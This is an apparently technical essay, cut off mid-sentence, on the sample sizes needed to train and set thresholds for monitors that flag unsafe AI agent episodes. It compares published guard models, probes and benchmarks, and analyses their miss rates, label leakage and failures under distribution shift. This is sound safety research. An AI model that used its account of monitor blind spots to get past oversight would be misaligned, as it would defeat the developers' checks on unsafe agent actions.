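Neyman-Pearson classification minimises one type of error while keeping the other below a fixed limit. It is named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who treated hypothesis tests this way. A developer can use it to minimise false alarms while limiting misses, or the reverse.

Suppose the monitor flags episodes whose risk score is above a threshold, and the developer wants to keep its miss rate below α = 10%. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) concludes that the limit imposed on the sample has to be stricter than the one the developer wants to meet. Choosing the highest threshold that misses no more than 10% of the unsafe episodes in the sample is therefore not enough. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) tested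 this method on 1,000 simulated data sets with a limit of 5%, and the true error rate was below the limit in only about half of them. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several held-out parts of the data, did no better.

Tong and colleagues calculate how much stricter. Applied to the monitor, their method sets aside n unsafe episodes that played no part in training and uses one of their scores as the threshold. Let c be the score below which exactly a share α of all unsafe episodes fall. If the threshold is the lowest of the n scores, the miss rate exceeds α only when all n scores lie above c, which has probability (1 − α)^n. For this to be at most δ,

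n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is again 29 episodes. More episodes allow a higher threshold and so fewer false alarms. With 46 held-out unsafe episodes, the developer can set the threshold at the second-lowest score, and with 100, at the fifth-lowest. The obvious method would set it at the eleventh-lowest of 100, so that ten are missed, but this would leave a 58% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10%.

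The minimum of 29 applies only to the held-out episodes. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the guarantee holds for any number of training examples. A monitor trained on too few episodes still meets the limit on misses, but does so by flagging a large share of the safe ones.

Tong and colleagues also tried the method on data about mass killings by states, where 60 of 6,365 observations preceded the start of one. Half of the 60 were held out, barely enough to limit misses to 10% with 95% confidence. For the best of three classifiers, they suggested limiting misses to 20%, with 90% confidence, if political scientists could accept a false-alarm rate of up to 40%. At those limits, only about 2% of the warnings would be correct. The guarantee also assumes that the examples within each class are independent, which thirty unsafe runs of one scenario would not be.

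### How many unsafe episodes training needs

Choosing a monitor's weights takes far more unsafe episodes than choosing its threshold. Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, study how to minimise misses while limiting false alarms. They first assume that the distribution of safe episodes is known, which is roughly true if the developer has very many of them. They then compare the chosen monitor's miss rate with that of the best monitor in its class that meets the false-alarm limit. For every class with a VC dimension d of at least 3, the worst-case difference is of order √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of unsafe episodes. With d = 101 and all constants set to one, reducing the difference to 10 percentage points takes 10,100 unsafe episodes, or 10.1 million random episodes if one in 1,000 is unsafe.

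The earlier bound for overall error gives a similar figure. At p = 0.001, an extra 10 percentage points of misses add only 0.0001 to the overall error, so ε has to be 0.0001. If the class includes a monitor that never flags, L* is at most 0.001, and the bound requires about 12 million episodes. If some linear monitor makes no errors, the realizable rate applies to the unsafe episodes alone, and about 1,040 of them are enough. Collecting that many takes about a million random episodes.

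Kalan and Kpotufe trace the slow rate to a geometric condition in which two monitors in the class both pass some input, and each also flags an input that the other passes. Choosing between two such monitors requires evidence about which kinds of unsafe episode are more common. Thresholds on a single score never meet this condition, because lowering the threshold only adds flags. The lowest threshold within the false-alarm limit therefore catches at least as many unsafe episodes as any other permitted threshold, whatever those episodes look like. A developer with a good risk score can thus set the threshold from safe episodes alone, and needs unsafe ones only to measure how many the monitor misses.

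Training can instead minimise the balanced error, which is the miss rate plus the false-alarm rate, so that both classes count equally however rare one is. Aghbalou and colleagues prove that choosing the monitor with the lowest balanced error on n random examples gives a balanced error within order 1/√(np) of the best possible. This holds up to logarithmic factors when the monitors come from a set of fixed capacity. Since np is the expected number of unsafe examples, this is the usual agnostic rate with only those examples counted. Earlier bounds were of order 1/(p√n). For a million episodes at p = 0.001, that expression equals 1, which guarantees nothing, while 1/√(np) is about 0.03.

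The rate improves to 1/(np) under a Bernstein condition, which requires the variance of the excess loss to be at most a constant times its average. Logistic regression meets this condition if its weights and features are bounded and neither class lies in a flat subspace of the feature space. Aghbalou and colleagues found the faster rate in simulations with up to 10,000 examples, two features and several degrees of rarity. The faster rate applies to the smooth loss that logistic regression minimises, not to the number of classification errors.

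Balancing adds no information about unsafe episodes and can weight them too heavily. If p is the share of episodes that are unsafe, the monitor with the lowest balanced error flags every episode whose probability of being unsafe is at least p. At p = 0.001, it would flag a thousand episodes with a 0.1% risk each to catch one unsafe episode on average. That makes sense only if a miss is about a thousand times as bad as a false alarm. Where reviewers have limited time, an explicit limit on false alarms fits the developer's aim better.

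### The cost in human time

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to estimate how much human effort it takes to collect rare unsafe examples. The goal was for an agent to learn Atari games without ever taking an action that its overseers considered catastrophic. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a human watched every frame and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. A neural network then learned to imitate the human's decisions and took over. To avoid missing catastrophic actions, Saunders and colleagues blocked every action that the network scored above a low threshold and accepted the resulting false alarms.

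They estimated the human time C as

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat,

where t_human is the time needed to judge one observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs, and ρ is here the number of observations per catastrophic one, not a correlation. In the game Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. The overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophic examples were enough, which comes to roughly four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. With such an agent from the start, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In another game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, they estimated at least a year of watching.

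If one episode in 1,000 is unsafe (p = 0.001), then ρ = 1/p = 1,000, and a labeller must review an average of 1,000 episodes to find each unsafe one. At five minutes per episode, finding thirty unsafe episodes would take 5 × 1,000 × 30 minutes, or 2,500 hours.

The classifier blocked every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were simple. In Road Runner, where they varied more, it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version had failed there after 16 million frames, when the agent found a way of dying that the classifier didn't recognise. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of its 20,000 training frames. After retraining, the death rate was 20 times lower.

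Labelling errors are especially damaging when unsafe episodes are rare. If a labeller wrongly marks 1% of safe episodes as unsafe, then at p = 0.001 there are about ten false "unsafe" labels for every true one. Checking every "unsafe" label a second time removes most of these errors and involves only about 11 episodes in every thousand. Finding unsafe episodes that the labeller marked safe is much harder, because they are mixed in with the other 989 or so.

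Human oversight of this kind is still common in robot training. *UniIntervene++* (2026) says that earlier systems generally relied on the operator to watch, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper trains a separate agent to do these things and keeps the human as a backup.

Saunders and colleagues proposed several ways to reduce the human time needed, such as having agents seek out catastrophes early and calling on the human only in unfamiliar situations. Developers of monitors could use similar methods.

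### Enriching the sample

A developer can add unsafe episodes from incident reports or from attempts to provoke the agent. With 500 unsafe and 500 safe episodes, the developer can measure the miss rate and the false-alarm rate on 500 examples each, then use both rates and p to calculate the share of flags that would be correct in use. This assumes that the added unsafe episodes resemble those that occur in use.

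Logistic regression trained on an enriched sample with equal numbers of safe and unsafe episodes overstates the risk when the monitor is in use. Under the same assumption, adding ln(p/(1 − p)) to the constant b corrects the probabilities without changing the other weights. At p = 0.001, this term is −6.9.

Often the developer has many unlabelled episodes and a crude filter, such as a prompted judge, that picks out suspicious ones. The developer can sample suspicious episodes for labelling at a high probability and the rest at a low one, then weight each labelled episode by one over its probability of selection. The weighted averages are unbiased as long as every episode had some chance of selection.

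Suppose there are a million episodes, of which 1,000 are unsafe. The filter marks 10,000 as suspicious, including 800 of the unsafe ones. The developer labels 5,000 of the suspicious episodes and 5,000 of the other 990,000, choosing at random within each group. This yields about 400 unsafe episodes from the suspicious group and about one from the rest. Labelling 10,000 episodes chosen at random from the full million would yield about ten.

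The 400 unsafe episodes each have a weight of 2, and the one the filter overlooked has a weight of 198. If the monitor misses that one, the estimated miss rate rises by 20 percentage points. There is a 36% chance that the sample contains no overlooked episode, in which case the estimate leaves out a fifth of all unsafe episodes. Aghbalou and colleagues note that theories of learning from biased samples usually assume a fixed upper limit on such weights. A developer gains less from enrichment as the weights grow, and they are largest for the unsafe episodes that are hardest to find.

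### Synthetic episodes

Developers can also generate unsafe episodes. Older methods such as SMOTE interpolate between existing examples of the rare class. Thirty unsafe episodes can yield thousands of interpolated ones, but these contain no evidence about kinds of unsafe behaviour missing from the thirty. A language model can write episodes of new kinds, or researchers can plan them, as *StepGuard* does. Developers train many guard models on such data.

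Generating unsafe episodes works to the extent that they cover what the real agent does. If they leave out kinds of behaviour that make up 20% of real unsafe episodes, the miss rate can stay near 20% however many episodes the developer generates. If only the unsafe episodes are synthetic, a monitor may also learn to recognise traces of the generator, such as its phrasing. Generating the safe episodes in the same way reduces that risk.

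Because of both problems, a low miss rate on synthetic episodes is weak evidence of a low miss rate on real ones. A developer with only thirty real unsafe episodes may do best to train on synthetic data and keep all thirty for testing.

### Choosing which episodes to label

In active learning, the training method chooses which inputs to have labelled, which can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose episodes are unsafe if their risk score is above some unknown threshold, and safe otherwise. The developer sorts a million unlabelled episodes by score and asks for the label of the middle one. If it is safe, so is every episode below it, and the search continues in the upper half. Each label halves the number of episodes left to search, so about twenty labels are enough to classify the whole million, even if only one episode in a thousand is unsafe.

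Disagreement-based active learning extends this idea to other classes of monitors. The learner keeps every monitor that fits the labels so far and requests a label only for inputs in the region of disagreement, where at least two of these monitors give different verdicts. If the class contains a perfect monitor, the existing labels already determine the correct verdict on every input outside that region.

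Active learning saves more labels the faster this region shrinks, which the disagreement coefficient θ measures. For each share r, we take all monitors that differ from the best one on at most a share r of episodes, and divide the probability that at least two of them disagree on an episode by r. θ is the largest value of this ratio over all r. For thresholds on one score, θ is at most 2, because these monitors can disagree only on episodes within a share r on either side of the best threshold. When θ is small, the number of labels grows roughly as θ·d·ln(1/ε), instead of d/ε without active learning.

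Rare unsafe behaviour can make θ very large. If the right monitor flags 0.1% of episodes, a monitor that flags an entirely different 0.1% disagrees with it on only 0.2% of episodes. A rich class contains so many such monitors that, for nearly every episode, at least one disagrees with the right monitor, which makes θ about 1/0.002 = 500. Until the learner finds its first unsafe episode, almost all label requests are equally useful, so it must search at random.

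*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* gives a precise result for linear rules when the features follow a normal distribution. In *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025), the learner may request labels for any inputs it likes, and the number of requests is of order

min(1/p, 1/ε) + d · (a power of ln(1/ε)),

apart from logarithmic factors. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best rule's error, plus ε. Without label noise, a learner could find the rare class quickly by asking about extremely unusual inputs. With even a little noise concentrated on such inputs, these answers become worthless, and the first term is unavoidable. In the running example, with ε = 0.0001, it is about 1,000 labels, which is how many random episodes it takes to find one unsafe one.

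One wrong label can also make the basic procedure eliminate the best monitor. Agnostic methods instead drop a monitor only when its record is clearly worse than another's. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (Hanneke, 2011) reports that the first such method, A², never learns significantly more slowly than ordinary error minimisation. But for years, general results showed an improvement only when θ or a similar quantity was small.

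Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, removed this restriction by proving that every class benefits from active learning when no monitor in it is perfect. The leading term in the number of labels is the term for random labelling multiplied by a factor proportional to L*, the error of the best monitor. This factor is small when unsafe behaviour is rare, because L* is at most p if the class includes a monitor that never flags. At p = 0.001, the leading term could shrink about a thousandfold if the constant of proportionality is near one. The remaining terms may be large, and the first unsafe episodes still have to be found.

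### Learning from safe and unsafe verdicts

An agent can also gather the informative examples itself. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2023), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, consider an agent that learns a task while a labeller, between episodes, judges individual actions as safe or unsafe. Their algorithm, SABRE, works in rounds:

- It keeps every safety rule in a given class that fits the labels so far, and restricts the agent to actions that are safe under all of these rules.
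- It trains the agent to reach states where the rules disagree about some action.
- It runs the agent and asks the labeller about the disputed actions in the states reached.

After the last round, SABRE trains the agent on the actual task under the same restriction. The labeller can judge actions the agent has not taken, so the developer gets examples of unsafe actions without waiting for any to happen. SABRE's labels can come later, whereas Saunders and colleagues' overseer had to be present at every step.

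Apart from further logarithmic factors, the number of labels is at most of order

A · H² · d_Π · d_θ² · d_VC · ln(1/ε) · ln(1/δ).

A is the number of possible actions, H is the number of steps per episode, and d_VC is the VC dimension of the class of safety rules. The factor d_Π measures how many ways of acting are needed to cover all the states a safe agent can reach, d_θ is an upper limit on the disagreement coefficient, and ε is the tolerated loss of reward. The number of episodes in the bound grows at least as H⁴/ε, so reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.005 requires at least ten times as many episodes but fewer than twice as many labels.

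With 50 steps, a VC dimension of 101 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula still gives 2.3 million labels, even if A, d_Π and d_θ are all set to 1. Bennett and colleagues needed far fewer in a small simulated task with four actions and five steps per episode. The labeller judged about 0.2% of the state-action pairs encountered in 7,000 episodes, and the agent took no unsafe action. A simpler method, which pursued the task directly and requested labels for uncertain actions along the way, also did well but learned the safety rule more slowly.

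SABRE's guarantee requires correct labels, a class that contains the true safety rule, and a way of acting known to be safe, such as stopping. A coding agent can always stop, but it can also write an almost unlimited number of commands, and the bound grows in proportion to A. If no rule in the class matches exactly what the user authorised, the remaining rules may all classify an unsafe command as safe, and SABRE would then permit it without asking the labeller.

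## Trained monitors compared with the bounds

By the earlier rough estimates, a linear monitor with 100 features needs between 2,100 and 41,600 labelled episodes to reach an error of 5%. The bounds give no usable number for a guard model with billions of weights, but developers have trained such models on about 1,000 to more than 100,000 examples. Their best models score between about 70% and 93% on ATBench, a common test set.

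### Six monitors and their training data

*AgentDoG* uses more than 100,000 synthetic episodes. For each one, a planning program selects a source of risk, a way for the agent to fail and a type of harm. It also sets in advance whether the episode will end safely, then writes a plan that language models follow to generate the episode. Automatic checks discard about 48% of the generated episodes. Each episode's label is its planned outcome, which a language model checks against the finished text.

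*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) trains on about 1,000 examples selected from a larger pool. Its developers write a small set of prompts with correct and incorrect verdicts, calculate which change to the model's weights would favour the correct verdicts, and keep the examples that push the weights furthest in that direction. More than 1,000 examples therefore had to be produced and labelled.

*BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of a working agent instead of simulated runs. The researchers extracted attack methods from 110 papers, turned them into a pool of 7,308 tasks and collected runs by OpenClaw, an agent that operates a computer. They labelled each run as a whole, but did not report how many runs they labelled.

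*StepGuard* builds its episodes in groups of four. One episode is unsafe. Two repeat its steps up to the unsafe action, where the agent instead refuses or finds a safe alternative. The fourth is a separate, harmless episode with the same tools. The developers took 3,000 examples from these groups for fine-tuning and 4,000 for a second training stage, which uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct verdicts.

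*SkillAtlas* (Tian, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts, before the agent acts, whether carrying out a user's request will cause harm. The monitor reads the request and the definition of a skill, which is a reusable package of instructions and code. The labels come from recorded runs.

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, train a linear probe on a language model's activations without changing the model's weights. Their training sets average 5,700 episodes, drawn from six benchmarks.

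| Monitor | Training data | Label | Base model | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDoG* | Over 100,000 synthetic episodes | Safe or unsafe | Qwen3-4B | ATBench, 500 episodes | 92.8% |
| The same model | The same | The same | The same | ATBench, 1,000 episodes | 64.0% |
| *AgentDoG 1.5* | About 1,000 selected episodes | Verdict with written reasons | Qwen3.5-4B | ATBench, 1,000 episodes | 72.4% |
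| Feng and colleagues | Agent runs from a pool of 7,308 tasks | Safe or unsafe | Qwen3-Guard-8B | ATBench, 500 episodes | 86.4% |
| *StepGuard* | 7,000 synthetic examples, half of them single actions | Verdict, type of risk, unsafe step | Qwen3-4B | ATBench, 1,000 episodes | 71.2% |
| Tian and colleagues | 960 requests | Safe or unsafe | Llama-3.1-8B | 240 further requests | 77.0% |
| Jiao and Anderson | About 5,700 episodes | Safe or unsafe | Qwen3-4B, unchanged | Held-out part of ATBench | 93.5% |

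The scores are accuracies, except that Jiao and Anderson report macro-F1. Macro-F1 averages a combined measure of misses and false alarms over the two classes, and is close to accuracy on a balanced test. Tian and colleagues' monitor reached 72.5% with Qwen3-4B as the base model. The methods they compared it with, which were not trained on their labels, scored 45.0% to 51.0%.

ATBench has two versions, and scores on them are not comparable because the second is much harder for some monitors but no harder for others. The first version has 250 safe and 250 unsafe episodes, and the second has 503 safe and 497 unsafe. The first AgentDoG model's accuracy drops from 92.8% on the first version to 64.0% on the second. Its published precision and recall imply that it falsely flags about 60% of the safe episodes in the second version, compared with 10% in the first. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, used as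 a prompted judge, drops from 90.0% to 69.0%, while that of Gemini 3 Flash stays at about 76%.

### The distance from the VC figures

The probe, which was trained on 5,700 examples, is the easiest monitor to compare with the theory. Qwen3-4B represents each token by 2,560 activations, so a linear rule on them has a VC dimension of 2,561. A macro-F1 of 93.5% means an error of roughly 6.5% on a balanced test. Reaching that error would take 39,000 examples at the realizable rate with constants of one, and about 850,000 by Høgsgaard's formula with its proven constants.

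The gap is far larger for the guard models. Guaranteeing AgentDoG's error of 7.2% on the first version of ATBench would take about 890 billion episodes, using the earlier limit of 64 billion on the VC dimension and constants of one.

These results do not contradict the bounds, because the bounds describe the worst-case distribution of episodes and a benchmark is only one distribution. If a benchmark score measures what it appears to measure, a high score is evidence that the benchmark's episodes are far easier to classify than the worst case.

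### Learning curves

A learning curve plots error against the number of training episodes, and its shape can show whether more episodes would help. The main results in the table come from one training size per monitor, so we can't use them to tell how fast the error falls or whether it levels off. Feng and colleagues plot training loss, but against optimisation steps rather than episodes. For their largest Qwen-based model, the loss falls to 0.0015, so the model fits its training labels almost perfectly. The same model correctly classifies only 57.8% of the cases in R-Judge, a benchmark of recorded agent interactions.

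*StepGuard* reports results from training on all 3,000 fine-tuning examples and from retraining without 186 of them, which were removed because they used tools very similar to those in the benchmarks. If the error were proportional to 1/n, it should have risen from 20.8% to about 22.2%. Instead it fell to 19.1%, while accuracy on individual benchmarks changed by between −2.4 and +3.2 points. Random variation between training runs could easily hide the effect of removing 6% of the data.

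The learning curve for Dhodapkar and Pishori's five-level monitor levelled off near 74%. If that is the ceiling, the shortfall fell from 8.4 points with 35 episodes to 1.7 with 178, which is almost exactly a 1/n rate, or an exponent of 1. But the exponent is sensitive to the assumed ceiling. A ceiling of 73% would give about 1.5, and 75% about 0.8. An exponent of one half, the agnostic rate, would need a ceiling of nearly 78%, well above the observed plateau. This monitor estimates a small table of transition probabilities, so its curve is weak evidence of how a guard model learns.

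The developer in the running example can plot a learning curve with little extra work. After setting aside test episodes, the developer trains the monitor on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the rest, and measures each version on the same test episodes. Each doubling of the training set halves the excess error over the best monitor at the 1/n rate, and cuts it by 29% at the 1/√n rate. If the error stops falling, the features, the labels or the variety of scenarios are limiting the monitor, and more episodes of the same kind won't help much. The smaller training sets should leave out whole scenarios rather than some runs of every scenario, or the curve will flatten too early.

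### Features learned before training

A guard model starts from a base model that can already process language and code, and that may represent the difference between safe and unsafe behaviour before it is trained on any labelled episodes. If so, training only has to find that representation.

Jiao and Anderson tested this with pairs of episodes that have the same messages and final action, and differ only in the description of the tool that the agent calls. In one episode of each pair, that description lacks some information. At each layer of the model, they averaged the difference in activations between the unsafe and safe episodes, then checked whether the resulting direction ranked the unsafe episode higher in other pairs. At the best layer of a general-purpose model, it did so for 98% of the pairs. When they made the same edit to the description of a tool that the agent never called,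 the ranking was close to chance.

The guard models' own verdicts were no better than chance on these pairs, even though a direction in the same models' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. The activations therefore contained information that the verdicts did not reflect.

A second test varies the number of trained parameters while keeping the data fixed. With the same base model and the same 5,700 episodes, Jiao and Anderson's readouts of the unchanged model did about as well as fine-tuning all of its weights. Based on VC dimension, full fine-tuning should need millions of times as many examples as the readouts. Its success with the same number suggests that training reaches only a small part of the space of possible weights.

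The *AgentDoG 1.5* results point the same way. Models of different sizes from one family, all trained on about 1,000 examples, scored as follows:

| Parameters | ATBench, 1,000 episodes | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 60.3% | 75.7% |
| 2 billion | 69.0% | 71.5% |
| 4 billion | 72.4% | 92.2% |

The largest model did best on both benchmarks, although the middle model did slightly worse than the smallest on R-Judge. If capacity determined the number of examples needed, having so few should have reduced the largest model's performance the most. But larger base models have better features as well as more capacity, and here the features seem to have mattered more.

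Some monitors need no labelled episodes. On the second version of ATBench, GPT-5.4 scored 73.7% and Gemini 3 Flash 76.4% with only written instructions, compared with 71.2% and 72.4% for the trained models in the table. A variant of *AgentDoG 1.5* that also learned to diagnose the type of risk scored 78.4%. Training on labelled episodes made a smaller model about as good as a large one given only instructions.

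Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, though. Qwen3-4B scored 61.6% on the first version of ATBench before AgentDoG's training and 92.8% after it. In Tian and colleagues' test, where the verdict depends on what will happen when the skill runs, general models and existing guards did no better than chance, and training on 960 labels raised accuracy to between 72% and 77%.

### Separation and effective dimension

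Good features still leave the question of how many examples it takes to find the right direction among 2,560 activations. A simple model gives an answer. Suppose that safe and unsafe episodes form two round clouds in k dimensions, equally common, with centres s standard deviations on either side of a known midpoint. The developer reverses the sign of every safe example and averages all n of them. The average is the true direction plus a random error whose squared length is about k/n. If the monitor flags everything on the unsafe side of the midpoint along this direction, its error is about

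Φ(−s² / √(s² + k/n)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With s = 2, the best possible error is 2.3%, and training comes close to it quickly:

| Labelled examples | Error with k = 100 | Error with k = 2,560 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 5.9% |
| 5,700 | 2.3% | 2.9% |

With 100 features and 1,000 episodes, the excess error is about a tenth of a percentage point, compared with a rough worst-case estimate of 15 points when the best monitor errs on 2% of episodes. The difference comes entirely from how the data are distributed.

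In this model, n has to be much larger than k/s². The margin formula gives roughly the same ratio, because a typical input has a squared length of about k and lies about s from the boundary, so (R/γ)² is roughly k/s². If the episodes vary in only r directions, k is replaced by r, the effective dimension of the data. Wide separation and low effective dimension therefore both reduce the number of episodes needed by making this ratio smaller.

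Published results offer a partial check on whether real activations look like this. A moderate separation, s = 1.6, would be enough to produce the probe's 6.5% error on ATBench with 5,700 examples and 2,560 activations. Jiao and Anderson's main results don't include a margin that would confirm this value of s.

Their probe on Llama-3.1-8B gives firmer evidence that the number of activations isn't what matters. Llama has 4,096 of them, enough for a linear rule to fit almost any labelling of 5,700 points. Yet the Llama probe averaged 81.6% on new episodes from the six benchmarks, about the same as the Qwen probe's 80.7%. Both were trained with a penalty on large weights. Among the many rules that fit, this penalty favours those with a wide margin.

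Jiao and Anderson also split their pairs into two halves and estimated the direction from each. At best, the two estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, where 1 means identical and unrelated directions would be near 0. If the random errors in the two halves are independent, this similarity is the square of each estimate's similarity to the true direction. An estimate from half the pairs would then have a similarity to the true direction of 0.90 in Qwen and 0.93 in Llama.

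One direction isn't enough for every kind of unsafe behaviour. In the same study, the direction for harmful content was nearly at right angles to the one for unsafe use of tools, and each did worse at ranking pairs of the other kind. A linear probe can add the two together, so needing two directions isn't a problem, but the number of directions matters if every new kind of behaviour requires another.

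*StepGuard* compared a model trained on two sources of risk with one trained on the same number of examples from all eight. On the six sources the first model had never seen, it was right on 74.9% of episodes, compared with 76.8% for the second model and 49.6% for the untrained base model, so most of what it had learned carried over to the new sources.

But all of those test episodes came from ATBench. When Jiao and Anderson left each benchmark out of training in turn, the Qwen probe's average score fell from 80.7% to 62.6%, and its score on ATBench fell from 93.5% to 59.8%. The width of the ATBench score's confidence interval suggests that about 200 of the benchmark's 1,000 episodes were used for testing, which leaves at most 800 for training. Training on thousands of episodes from the other five benchmarks got the probe not far above chance on ATBench, and adding those 800 or fewer raised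 its score above 90%. Effective dimension therefore seems low within one collection of episodes and considerably higher across collections.

### More information per example

The VC bounds assume one bit per example, but several of these monitors learn from more than that. In *AgentDoG 1.5*, GPT-5.4 wrote out the reasoning behind each verdict. By the earlier count of possible prompts, a 200-token text can carry up to about 3,300 bits, though most of them describe wording rather than safety. The student model scored 72.4%, close to its teacher's 73.7%, as one would expect if the examples mainly transferred the teacher's judgement. The base model, tools and selection method also changed between the two versions of AgentDoG, so this result doesn't prove that reasons can replace data.

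Matched pairs also make the comparison between safe and unsafe behaviour more precise, because whatever the two episodes share cancels out. If a feature has variance v in each episode and its values in the two members of a pair have correlation ρ, the difference between those values has variance 2v(1 − ρ), compared with 2v for two unrelated episodes. At ρ = 0.9, one matched pair estimates the average difference as precisely as ten unmatched pairs. Correlation between steps or runs, by contrast, made the measurement of an error rate less precise.

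A pair of branches with a shared prefix has this structure. If the task, user and files are the same in both, none of them can predict the label, so the model has to use the action. *StepGuard*'s published ablations test two related choices with the number of examples held constant, though they don't isolate the effect of the shared prefix. Adding labels on unfinished episodes raised the average accuracy on three benchmarks from 80.4% to 83.8%. Adding harmless episodes with the same tools raised the F1 score on a test of harmful requests from 69.2 to 75.2, presumably by preventing the model from treating certain tools as unsafe in themselves.

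### Test sets with an artificial share of unsafe episodes

The original version of ATBench has 250 unsafe and 250 safe episodes. The first AgentDoG model missed 11 of the unsafe ones and falsely flagged 25 of the safe ones. At these error rates, if 1 in 1,000 episodes in real use were unsafe, only about 1 in 100 of the model's flags would be correct. Its 92.8% accuracy on a balanced test therefore doesn't show that it was trained on enough episodes for real use.

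The opposite imbalance can make a monitor look better than it is. Feng and colleagues' headline result is an average accuracy of 82.4% on AgentHazard, compared with 38.8% for existing guard models. The published accuracies, recalls and F1 scores imply that each of their four test sets contained 263 runs, most of them unsafe:

| Model driving the agent | Unsafe runs | Accuracy of flagging everything | Average of the three trained guards |
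|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 195 | 74.1% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 187 | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 244 | 92.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 227 | 86.3% | 89.1% |

On the runs driven by Gemini, a monitor that flags everything would score higher than all three trained guards. On the runs driven by GPT-5.5, the trained guard based on Llama falsely flagged 32 of the 68 safe runs. The existing guards scored so low largely because several of them flagged almost nothing. The trained monitors certainly learned something, but less than the rise from 38.8% to 82.4% suggests.

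### Labels written by models

Four language models labelled the original ATBench and agreed on 273 episodes. Human reviewers checked a random fifth of these, about 55, and confirmed every label, so at most about 5% of the 273 labels are wrong, with 95% confidence. Two experts independently reviewed each of the other 227 episodes. This review was careful by the field's standards, and large errors in the test labels are unlikely.

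The comparison with other models is less reliable because two of them, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were also among the four labellers. Some of their mistakes may have ended up in the answer key, so their scores of 90.0% and 87.2% may be slightly too high.

The training labels had far less human review. AgentDoG's labels come from a generator's plan and an automatic check, and Feng and colleagues' labels come from an automated annotation step. If such a labeller makes systematic errors, a monitor can learn those errors from relatively few examples, and a test labelled the same way won't expose them.

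### Training and test data from one generator

The most serious objection is that ATBench's episodes were generated with the same planning process as AgentDoG's training data. No tool in the test appears in training, but the risk taxonomy and the stages of generation are the same. The training and test episodes are therefore close to i.i.d., which is the ideal case for a learner, and their distribution is much narrower than that of real agents' behaviour.

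Such a process can also leave clues to the label in the text. After the last step of each synthetic episode, AgentDoG's generator adds a short summary of how the agent dealt with the attack, if the episode is safe, or how the attack succeeded, if it is unsafe. A monitor that reads the whole episode could learn to rely on these summaries. They can't fully reveal the label, since Gemini 3 Flash reads the same text and scores only about 76%, but a trained model may pick up regularities that an untrained one ignores. A classifier trained only on the word frequencies in the same episodes would show how much of the score such clues can explain.

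A similar doubt applies to Tian and colleagues' result. Their 1,200 examples cover 200 skills, about six per skill, and they say they used stratified sampling to split them into training and test sets. Unless they kept all of a skill's examples in the same set, the monitor could do well by memorising which skills tend to cause harm. With 240 test examples, the 95% interval around 77.0% is about 71% to 82%, before allowing for similarity between examples.

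*StepGuard* measured how similar each test instruction was to its nearest neighbour in the training data. On every benchmark, at least 99.7% of test instructions had a similarity below 0.90. Tool descriptions overlapped more, which is why the developers retrained without the 186 examples. These results make copying an unlikely explanation for the scores. They don't rule out a style common to the training and test data, since two episodes from the same generator can be written in similar ways without sharing a sentence.

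Results on independently produced episodes are mixed. Feng and colleagues trained only on OpenClaw runs, yet reached 86.4% on the first version of ATBench, close to the 87.4% and 87.6% of AgentDoG's own 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. *StepGuard* reports 82.0% accuracy for its own model and 57.0% for AgentDoG's on 100 runs from a separate agent system, which its developers labelled by hand. With only 100 runs, StepGuard's true accuracy could be anywhere from 73% to 88%. Still, StepGuard's model generalised better after training on 7,000 examples than AgentDoG's, whose training data came from a pool of more than 100,000. The training method also mattered, even without new data. A standard version of the reinforcement learning stage gave 75.0% on the same runs, and a version that put more weight on whichever class the model was getting wrong more often gave 82.0%.

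## When the agent in use differs from the agent in the training data

Every guarantee so far assumes that future episodes come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Developers break this assumption whenever they change the agent.

Suppose the developer in the running example trains the linear monitor on 1,000 episodes and then gives the agent a tool for sending e-mail. The feature that records whether the agent sent an e-mail was zero in every training episode, so the labels don't constrain its weight. A training method that penalises large weights will set that weight to zero, however many of the old agent's episodes it uses, and the monitor's score won't depend on whether the agent sends e-mail. If 10% of the new agent's episodes involve e-mail, and the monitor misclassifies half of those and 2% of the rest, its error rate is 6.8%.

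Longer episodes cause errors even when each step resembles the training data. If a monitor raises false alarms independently on 0.1% of steps, it flags 4.9% of safe 50-step episodes but 39% of safe 500-step episodes. Features that accumulate, such as the number of files read so far, also reach values that no training episode contained.

Replacing the underlying language model can change the agent's behaviour in ways that nobody can list in advance. Jiao and Anderson's probe scored not far above chance on ATBench when they trained it only on other benchmarks. This gives an idea of how much performance a classifier can lose, although in their test the whole dataset changed, not just the agent.

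### A bound for two distributions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound a classifier's error on one distribution by its error on another. Applied to an old and a new agent, their theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ, every monitor h in a class of VC dimension d satisfies

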